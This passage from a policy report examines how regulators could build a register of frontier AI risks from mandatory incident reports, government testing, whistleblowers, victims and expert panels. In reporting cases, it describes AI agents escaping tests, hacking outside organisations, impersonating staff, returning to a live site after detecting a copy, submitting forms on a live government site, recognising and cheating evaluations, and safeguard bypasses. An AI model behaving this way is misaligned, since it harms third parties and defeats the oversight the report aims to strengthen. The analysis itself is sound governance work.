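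The EPA brought a case in 2004, alleging that DuPont should have reported both findings. DuPont settled the eight alleged violations in December 2005 without admitting liability. It agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained. The penalty was roughly 0.04% of DuPont's annual sales, which were then about $27 billion.

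Independent research then established much of what is now known about the harm. A separate settlement with residents paid for a study of about 69,000 people and a panel of three epidemiologists, whom both sides had agreed on. By 2012 the panel had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

Other companies besides DuPont had unreported information. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced and capped penalties to companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted, and it received more than 10,000. Some companies probably sent marginal studies to be safe, since the cap meant that an extra study added little to their penalty. Even so, the response suggests that many studies had gone unreported despite 14 years of a legal duty to submit them. An AI regulator could make a similar offer for old escapes, and the lower penalties might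 encourage developers to search their logs.

### Which regulators can check the reports against something else?

| Regime | What companies must report | Second source | Evidence of what reports missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online safety, UK | Risk assessments, when Ofcom demands them | Surveys, police records, charities | Serious concerns about 11 platforms' assessments |
| Aviation, EU | Accidents and near misses | Independent investigators, flight recorders, radar | Only 45 of 71 stakeholders think the system collects every dangerous occurrence |
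| Medicines, US | Serious, unexpected reactions that drug makers learn of | Medical records, searched through Sentinel | Median of 94% unreported, in studies from 12 countries |
| Chemicals, US | Information suggesting a substantial risk | No routine check on companies' unreported findings | DuPont's 1981 finding reached the EPA after 20 years |

The chemical reporting duty came closest to relying on company reports alone, and DuPont stayed silent about PFOA for two decades. One case can't prove that the lack of a second source caused the delay. PFOA's effects are slow and hard to trace, so an independent check might also have missed them. But DuPont's documents came out only because residents sued.

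Known failures are also a poor basis for ranking these systems. Medicine looks worst in the table because researchers counted the reactions that nobody had reported. With two overlapping sources, they can estimate how many events both missed. California has no figure for unreported AI incidents, and it won't get one by counting the reports that Cal OES receives.

### Does the comparison hold for frontier AI?

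Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so a regulator can get to know each company, compare this quarter's report with the last one, and ask about every incident. It doesn't need a repository built for millions of reports.

Reports are harder to keep confidential when few people or companies could be involved, though. The European Commission found that in small aviation organisations, colleagues could sometimes work out from the circumstances who was involved in an occurrence, even after the authorities had removed the names. People in the AI industry could likewise work out which developer was involved from an anonymised report that several hundred AI agents had attacked another company.

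Underreporting is also a bigger problem when cases are few than it usually is in medicine. If a drug causes 1,000 serious reactions and doctors report 6% of them, the regulator still gets about 60 reports, which may be enough to reveal the problem. If a dangerous AI behaviour has appeared only three times, and each case has the same 6% chance of being reported, the chance that the regulator hears of it at all is about 17% (1 − 0.94^3). If developers reported half of cases, that chance would rise to about 88%. Both figures assume that the three reporting decisions are independent, but three cases at one secretive company could easily produce no report.

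A more serious difference is how quickly developers replace AI models. An aircraft type may fly for decades and a drug may stay in use for longer, so regulators can collect years of evidence about the same product. By the time an AI regulator had comparable evidence about a model, the developer would probably have replaced that model. Evidence about a kind of safeguard, such as network isolation, should stay useful for longer than evidence about any one model.

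Frontier AI also has few past accidents to learn from. Aviation assessors can judge how close a near miss came to a crash partly because investigators have studied so many crashes. Nobody has comparable experience with loss of control over AI. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the public AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but covered only tangible harm from systems already in use, which excluded near misses. They proposed that developers report near misses to governments, but SB 53 still does not cover most of them.

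AI developers do keep operating records, such as the transcripts Anthropic searched for escapes, and a regulator could use them much as the FDA uses medical records. It could write one query, have every developer run it, and compare the counts, without any company handing over its customers' conversations.

The weakness of this idea is that an AI developer would be searching for its own failures with its own tools, whereas the insurers and hospitals that run the FDA's queries don't make the drugs in question. An organisation that an AI agent has broken into, as Hugging Face was, is closer to the position of a hospital, because it has its own logs of what happened and less reason than the developer to understate it.

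## What can a government find out for itself?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of Sentinel, a second set of records that officials can query without relying on the manufacturer. A government can still check a developer's account by other means, such as testing the model or hearing from the company's employees and victims, but most of these methods depend on someone's cooperation.

| Source | What it can add to a register | Whose cooperation the government needs |
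| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of unreleased models | Capabilities and weak safeguards, before release | The developer's, unless a law compels access |
| Tests of models that anyone can download | The same, but only after release | Nobody's |
| Classified knowledge | Whether a model's advice on weapons would work, and who wants it | Nobody's outside government |
| Employees | Findings that the company left out | The employee's |
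| Victims | Incidents that the developer missed or kept quiet | The victim's |
| Public incident databases | Events that somebody has already made public | Nobody's |
| Expert panels | Estimates of likelihood and impact | The experts' |

### Tests that developers agree to

The US government tests frontier models through a small office in the Commerce Department. President Biden's administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. President Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the office since 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google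 DeepMind*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Developers often give the centre versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The centre also tests the safeguards. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the centre's earlier work with Anthropic showed that people could get past the company's safeguards by claiming human review had taken place or by substituting characters, and that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. This kind of evidence belongs in a register's safeguards field.

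Some tests need knowledge that only a government has. A developer's staff usually can't tell whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct, because the people who know are not allowed to tell them. CSET describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CAISI and the national laboratories have also worked on chemical and biological tests that use classified data.

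The centre cannot require any of this. The Next Web reported in May that companies could withdraw from the agreements at any time, and that the centre could not issue subpoenas or block releases. A company that discovered a dangerous capability could lawfully decline to submit the model and release it anyway.

The centre doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records that the centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Government testing may add most to a register for models like this, because disclosure duties are hard to enforce against a foreign company that gives its model away. But officials can start testing only after release, when it is too late to take the model back.

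The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. According to its 2025 factsheet on AI trends, its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to hours between model generations. An official could use such a figure to compare companies, which few developers' reports allow. The institute also observes misbehaviour directly, such as the unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's agents that it announced in August.

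### What happened to the plan for mandatory US reviews

In early May 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was considering a mandatory government review of AI models before release. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had prompted the idea. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. According to TechTarget, the draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of access.

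The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence and code-breaking, uses a classified benchmark to decide how capable at hacking a model must be to qualify. Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies.

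Trump also specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without a statute authorizing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the risks. Bills in Congress would make some evaluations mandatory.

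The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but did not publish it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose early access to American models, and no British disclosure law could easily replace that access.

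Some critics doubt that the reviews are voluntary in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no developer could miss the threat.

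That pressure probably gets officials more access than the order alone would, but they could also use it without good evidence. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the action against Anthropic partly concerned a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards. Rozenshtein, a law professor, described the government's letter as "standardless" and based on "contested technical facts". A good register entry on those safeguards would have helped both sides.

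The case of GPT-5.6 also shows that reviews before release can miss risks. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of the model, and the break-in at Hugging Face began two days later. An unreleased prototype did most of the damage, and a review period counted back from a model's release would never have begun for it.

### Europe's power to examine a model

The European Commission has a legal right to the access that American and British testers have to negotiate. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying, if the provider's answers to information requests were not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

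The systemic risk ground matters more for a register because it lets the Commission examine a model under Article 92 to find out how dangerous it is, even if nobody suspects the provider of breaking a rule. By contrast, the Commission can request information only to assess compliance.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt an evaluation by sending a "qualified alert". It can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, and it must give its facts and reasons. The AI Office can then ask for access through the model's programming interface (the connection that outside software uses) or by other technical means, including the source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Wilson Sonsini warns clients that a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

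Testing a model through its ordinary interface mostly shows how it behaves with its safeguards on. Reading the source code would reveal little about the model's abilities, which are in the weights. To get the versions without safeguards that developers voluntarily give CAISI, the AI Office would have to argue that they count as "appropriate technical means" under the Act, and the provider might contest that. The Act's exemption for research could also prevent the Office from examining models that a company uses only in its laboratory.

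The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. Its known enforcement steps since August have been requests for information. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office expects its informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers to continue and perhaps intensify.

### How reliable are government tests?

A government test is more independent than a company's, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The Next Web put the US centre's staff at fewer than 200. The real figure is probably far lower, since $10 million divided among 200 people would be only $50,000 each. The companies whose models it tests employ thousands of people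 and can keep working on a model for months.

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The White House forced out one director after four days, his successor resigned within months, and the head of its parent agency now fills in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials would move there. ABC News quotes critics who fear that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't judge whether its tests are good. Officials elsewhere in government may still see the results, which is enough for a confidential register but not a public one.

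The centre's mandate leaves out part of what a register needs. NIST says the centre will focus on "demonstrable risks" and lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control isn't on the list, though the examples don't exclude it. The executive order's classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for that benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that research centres funded by the government, rather than by developers, review the standard.

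Government testers also face the same technical problems as developers. A model that recognises a company's test may recognise an official one too, and the US centre has written about models that cheat in evaluations. Suppose the company's and the government's tests each miss a dangerous behaviour 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if both fail because the model can tell that it is being tested, they will still miss it 30% of the time, and the second clean result will make officials more confident in a wrong answer.

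Governments can make the second test more valuable by making it different from the first. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) describes a federal programme that grades models on data nobody else has, so a developer can't have trained its model on the questions, even by accident. Governments can also pay for skills they lack. *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that Scale AI has built a test of chemistry risks for government agencies. Once a test becomes public, though, it may end up in training data.

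### What employees can tell the government

An employee can tell officials about something that no outside test would find, such as a warning that managers ignored. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing employees who report a danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General or a federal authority, but it protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible.

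The limits would have mattered in OpenAI's case. A safety researcher who saw an agent using an improvised message board in May would probably have been covered, but an engineer repairing the July outage might not have been. Either would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the Act, or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An improvised message board is not strong enough evidence of either.

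California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected illegality, but an agent's odd behaviour may not be illegal. CSET cites current and former AI company employees who have complained that ordinary protections leave this gap. It recommends a secure line for staff to tell a federal body that a company has broken its public commitments or is endangering national security, perhaps with payments to compensate them for damage to their careers.

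Whistleblowers are still an unreliable source for a register. They report when something has upset them enough to take the risk, so officials can't assume from their silence that all is well. They may be most useful for telling a regulator which question to ask, because developers would find it much harder to evade an information notice that names the right experiment than one about incidents in general.

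### Victims, databases and private auditors

Victims can report an attack without the developer's permission, and they gave governments some of the best information of 2026. Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. A government that is itself a victim, as Australia's was, can also search its own logs. But victims see only the end of an attack. Hugging Face could describe what the intruders did on its servers, but not which model they ran on or which barrier had failed at OpenAI. Victims also can't report near misses that never reach another organisation.

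Public incident databases collect such events but can't uncover them, because their editors work mainly from what others have published. They can help an official find similar past cases, or notice that two companies have had the same failure. Counting their entries is a poor way to estimate how likely such events are, since a rise may only reflect more interest from journalists.

California has also passed laws on independent verifiers (SB 813) and AI auditors (AB 1405). The version of SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Bauer-Kahan's original version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

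Better verifiers and auditors could give California more people able to inspect a model, but whether they add to a register depends on who receives their findings. If an auditor reports only to the developer paying for the audit, the state learns little. A certificate is not much more useful, because it records that a model met a standard but omits details a register needs, such as how narrowly the model passed and what the tests left out.

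### Asking experts to estimate the risk

No test or incident report gives the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials have to estimate it, which they can do without a developer's help by asking a panel of experts to estimate the probability of the same scenarios. The Australian study that used the UK's national risk method is an example.

The 64 experts assessed five threats, which The Strategist defines:

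- agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy, but which people rely on
- agents that pursue goals their users didn't give them, or exceed their authority
- misuse of open-weight models after someone has removed the safeguards
- wider access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon
- laboratories losing control of a model, for example because it gets past containment

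The panel ranked wider access to dangerous capabilities as the top priority. They expected that, if it caused harm, Australia would suffer 201–1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in economic damage a year. A government register needs this kind of impact estimate for its own country, and a developer in San Francisco has no special knowledge of Australian hospitals or power stations.

These estimates depend on developers more than they appear to. In The Strategist, the researchers illustrate the cyber threat with OpenAI's tests, Google's discovery of software flaws and criminals' use of Anthropic's Claude. Experts outside the companies know little about unreleased models except what the companies publish. If a company concealed an escape, all 64 experts could underestimate the risk for the same reason, and averaging their answers would not correct the error.

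The study also dates from September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. The experts might now consider loss of control more likely. The researchers have made their scenarios and method available, so a government could repeat the exercise every few months, first giving the panel confidential test results that the experts would otherwise lack.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

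Developers made a striking recent discovery about AI risk. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before any AI found them. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to make public and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and wrote that there was no immediate threat to the public.

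The companies found the weaknesses by running their own tests on their own models. No public evidence suggests that a government had found them first, although an intelligence agency that had would probably have kept it secret.

Judging how much the discovery matters took state expertise. Someone had to check the mathematics, work out which government and military systems relied on it, and consider whether a hostile state might already know of the weaknesses. On 2 December, before the companies spoke, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both may be true if the weaknesses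 are hard to exploit today but endanger information that must stay secret for years. A register entry would need to separate the immediate threat from the long-term one, which only officials who know what the systems protect can do.

Probably no disclosure duty would have compelled the companies to report. The finding doesn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody stole a model, nobody was hurt, and the companies described no deception by the models. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has already happened. Under the Code of Practice, the finding might have appeared in a report to the AI Office when the models approached release, which could be months later.

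SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use come closest to covering this case. If either company had assessed the finding as a catastrophic risk, it would have had to send Cal OES a summary. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the obvious danger here is that people would use the mathematics themselves. Even if the duty had applied, the summary could have arrived three months later, and Cal OES is a state emergency office with no evident expertise in cryptography. For a secret this sensitive, the companies' choice to go straight to the federal government was better than what the law required.

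Officials can't count on the next developer to tell them about such a discovery. These two companies had good reasons to cooperate, since their own systems depend on the affected cryptography and they are moving those systems to newer standards by mid-2027. They also noted that laboratories outside the United States do such research too. A developer that wanted to sell the discovery, or whose own government wanted to use it, would not have contacted the US government.

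Britain's cyber agency learned of the weaknesses from the US government, then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It could check this because Britain employs its own cryptographers. A government without them would have had to trust the US government, which had learned of the discovery from the companies.

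## How much of a register could compelled reports fill?

Suppose an official has to write a register entry for the risk that an AI system carries out a damaging cyberattack without human direction. This example favors compelled reports because SB 53 lists this kind of attack, the EU's duties also cover it, and developers hold most of the technical records of the closest real cases.

The official first has to choose a scenario. In this example, the reasonable worst case is that an agent escapes from a test, breaks into a software supplier and uses that access to shut down the patient records of several hospital groups for a week. The table assumes that the official can read everything developers must send to California, New York, Illinois and the AI Office, including the reports that start in 2027 and 2028.

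| Field | Best existing report | How well it fills the field | What stays blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Safety frameworks | Well | Very little |
| Route to harm | Scenarios in the EU Code's Model Reports | Partly | What happens once the agent is inside someone else's network |
| Models with the capability | System cards, EU notifications and Model Reports | Well for large developers' released models | Internal models that summaries don't name, smaller developers' models, foreign open models |
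| Likelihood | Risk estimates in Model Reports | Badly | The chance that any AI system does this within two years |
| Impact | Risk estimates in Model Reports | Badly | Deaths, costs and lost services in a particular country |
| Safeguards and their strength | Frameworks, Model Reports, Illinois audits | Well for what the safeguards are, partly for their strength | How they hold up against attacks the developer didn't try |
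| Incidents and near misses | EU Code incident reports, state incident reports | Partly in the EU, badly in the US | Most near misses, and whatever the developer didn't notice |
| Confidence | Model Reports' notes on uncertainty and outside evaluators | Badly | Whether anyone else could repeat the results |
| Date of last check | Dates on quarterly summaries and Model Reports | Partly | When anyone last compared the entry with all current models |

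The official could draft five fields from the reports: the hazard, the route to harm, the models, the safeguards and the date. The likelihood, impact and confidence fields would be almost empty. The UK's method ranks risks by likelihood and impact, so the official couldn't place this entry on the grid.

The reports cover safeguards best because the developer designed them and the laws explicitly require information about them. But even an honest description can overstate their strength. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had described those systems to a regulator a month earlier, it would have omitted these vulnerabilities because it didn't know about them.

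The impact field needs facts about hospitals, such as how long they can work on paper and whether they all use the same supplier. Rewording the developers' forms would not supply these facts. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't have to do it alone. This is right about the impact field, but it is incomplete as an argument against regulating developers, since an escape starts with them.

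### Why the likelihood field stays blank

Model Reports come closest to giving a likelihood, but they may contain only a qualitative estimate for one company's model. Suppose instead that every company gave a number, and five developers each estimated a 2% chance of such an attack by their own models over two years.

If the five 2% risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is about 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). If all five developers rely on the same weak safeguard and would fail together, it could be as low as 2%. The two figures fall in different bands on the UK scale. No developer can see the others' safeguards in detail, so none can report how many weaknesses they share.

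If another five developers send no reports and each has a 5% chance, the total rises to about 30% (1 − 0.98^5 × 0.95^5), assuming all ten risks are independent. That is in the top band. Most of the risk would come from the half of the developers that sent the official no reports.

### Who and what the reports leave out

Smaller firms make up part of that missing half, because the state laws' revenue and computing thresholds exempt many of them from reporting on risk. EU rules cover more of these companies, but only if they offer models in Europe.

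Foreign developers of openly released models leave a gap that better enforcement could only partly close. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no logs of what they do with it. A Chinese company that wanted to obey every law in the table could report its own tests and safeguards, but not an attack that used a copy stripped of those safeguards.

Some incidents happen at companies that aren't developers. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October in which Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm, gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for benchmark answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and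 twice returned to the real one. Both organisations published accounts, though Neely says no regulator required them to.

In a similar case, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The state laws make the developer responsible for reporting, but in cases like these the evaluator has the logs and may notice the problem first.

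Attacks that involve several companies' models are harder still. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. If one company's model found the flaw, a second company's model wrote the code and a third company's agent ran it, each developer could conclude that its own model's contribution was not material.

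Together, the companies may know more about such risks than any government does. Firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The state laws don't require developers to report these exchanges.

### Why officials can't simply merge the reports

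No official can read all the reports in the table, and putting them in one place would not be enough to create a register, partly because the laws define reportable events differently.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing on a practice copy of a US visa form had switched to the State Department's live site when the copy wouldn't load. The model submitted 20 unfinished applications in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself told the government.

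Nobody was hurt, so the episode almost certainly isn't a critical safety incident in California, and it probably isn't a serious incident in the EU. But it is the kind of event that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force formed in October, wants to hear about. The task force has told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer adds that it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that refused, because Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires such reports.

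Officials who agreed that the visa episode was an incident might still disagree about whether to count it as one incident or 20. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, and uses a broad one that covers harm and near misses. The scope of the EU's term "serious incident" is also uncertain. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice both give it a broad meaning, but neither binds companies or courts, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains.

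A model that falls between the EU's computing threshold and the higher American one would appear in European files but not in American ones. An official comparing the two sets of files might take the missing American report as a sign that the model had caused no trouble in the United States.

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell whether two reports describe the same event. Suppose California's annual summary counts six incidents, New York's five and Illinois's five, all without company names. The true total could be anywhere from six, if California also counted every incident the other two states did, to 16, if no incident was counted twice. The states could find out by comparing the original reports, but none of them has to. California's rule on sharing incident reports with other agencies also doesn't cover the summaries of internal use.

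OpenAI sees the laws as more alike than this. *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, its policy paper, argues that the three states have reached a "meaningful consensus" on core requirements, which Congress should now adopt nationally. A federal law would gather the scattered American reports in one place, but there would be very few of them if Congress also copied the states' definition of an incident.

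A central office could start collecting reports before the laws are identical. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a federal coordinator that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and others, then pass the important ones to agencies able to act. They also proposed a common language for the reports, after many of the experts they interviewed complained that definitions were too vague. They warn that vagueness can produce too many reports from companies afraid of liability for staying silent, and too few from companies unsure whether the law protects what they send. If one office held all the reports, though, a single leak could expose every developer's secrets.

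### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

A merged collection would still not show how much is missing from it. To estimate that, officials need a second list of incidents from sources other than the developers' reports. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from such sources, namely researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and voluntary announcements.

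Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year, outside sources find 15, and five incidents are on both lists. Developers reported five of the 15 incidents that outside sources found, or a third. If they also reported a third of all incidents, the total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Thirty of these are on at least one list (20 + 15 − 5), and the other 30 are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

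The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other, which is often false for AI incidents. A developer has more reason to report an attack once the victim has announced it, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With ten incidents on both lists, the formula gives 30. If researchers ignored cases that developers had already reported, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. With two incidents on both lists, the formula gives 150.

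The calculation also goes wrong if some incidents are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there really are 60 incidents, of which 20 are conspicuous and 40 are quiet:

| | True number | Reported | Found by outsiders | On both lists | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspicuous | 20 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| Quiet | 40 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| All together | 60 | 20 | 15 | 7 | 43 |

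The two lists are as long as before, but the combined estimate is 17 incidents too low because both sources mostly catch the conspicuous ones. Officials can correct this by estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately, if they can tell which are which and have enough cases of each. The estimate of 40 quiet incidents depends on a single incident that appears on both lists, and with two such incidents it would be 20.

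Victims and outside researchers cannot find escapes that never leave a developer's own network, so the estimate leaves out any the developer doesn't report. Covering them would require a second source inside the company.

Both lists also have to count the same kind of event over the same period, and officials have to recognise matches. If they overlooked two of the original five matches because company names were missing, the estimate would rise from 60 to 100. Even when all the conditions are met, the estimate is unreliable with so few matches, since four would give 75 and six would give 50.

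Officials should therefore treat the total as a rough guide, but the second list is useful even without it. In the original example, outsiders found ten incidents that developers had not reported, and an official could ask about each one. California may not yet be able to make the estimate, because the formula requires dividing zero by zero if Cal OES has received no incident reports.

### Better reports on unreleased models

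Charnock and colleagues have proposed more useful contents for the summaries of internal use. A company would report how an internal model differs from its public ones, how long the model works without human steering, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make the model fool its monitors. The answers would help fill the models field and give some evidence about how strong the safeguards are.

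Charnock and colleagues warn that the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and that publishing a sudden rise could push competitors to speed up. They also note that some of the benchmarks are expensive to run reliably. They suggest publishing only broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They acknowledge that a regulator could still find the company's practices alarming, although a register would benefit from that.

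The timing of reports matters as much as their content. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues. If a company started using such a model just after sending a quarterly summary and announced it six weeks later, the next summary would be due about seven weeks after the announcement. Maheshwari and colleagues want a report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would fill the register's date field much better than quarterly summaries.

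They also designed their format to satisfy SB 53, New York's law and the EU Code together. From 2027, a large developer on the default schedule will owe each of three states a quarterly summary, or 12 summaries a year in total. With a shared format, it could write four and send each one to all three states. Officials could compare the answers more easily, and companies would have less reason to complain.

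The worry about leaks is harder to answer. A list of the monitors that a model can fool would be valuable to a spy or a criminal, and every office that receives it is another place to steal it from. Maheshwari and colleagues would send their indicators of insider threats mainly to regulators and keep them out of public summaries. This helps only if the regulators have good security.

### Reporting near misses

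Widening the definition of an incident would improve the incidents field most. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent took an action, and rules on which records developers must keep. Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it, so better identification would make victims a more useful second source of information.

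California is moving in this direction. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The agencies' recommendations, which came out on 18 November, included wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

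Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would put a wider definition into law. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the bill would cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents and shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk.

A 24-hour deadline would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI announced its role the day after discovering it. The deadline could have mattered for the Australian portal breach. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Under AB 1, California might have learned of the breach a month before Australia did. The register would also need a later report on the cause.

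Reporting would burden officials as well as companies. If Bonta's allegation is correct, OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Five developers with that record would send Cal OES more than 400 reports, many of them trivial. O'Brien and colleagues cite as a warning the CyberTipline, a US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, which has struggled to manage the reports it receives. California could reduce the load by asking for a full account only of incidents in which an agent passed several barriers, and for a count of the rest.

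GovAI would also test "safe harbor" protections to encourage companies to report early and candidly. These would make reporting less damaging to the developer, which in the earlier worked example was enough to make testing worthwhile again. However, a careless company might escape punishment by confessing quickly. Protecting only mistakes, as aviation's "just culture" does, would limit that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

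AB 1 would do the most to fill the confidence field. It would require large developers to host state-assigned "embedded evaluators." An evaluator with enough access could watch a test, find out how many attempts the staff made, and ask to see results they left out of the summary. Such an evaluator would also provide a second source of information about escapes that never reach the internet.

The bill would require developers to assess risks before internal use as well as before release, so California would no longer depend on them choosing to do so. It would also let Cal OES order a company to disclose information relevant to an incident, much as a regulator does with an information notice.

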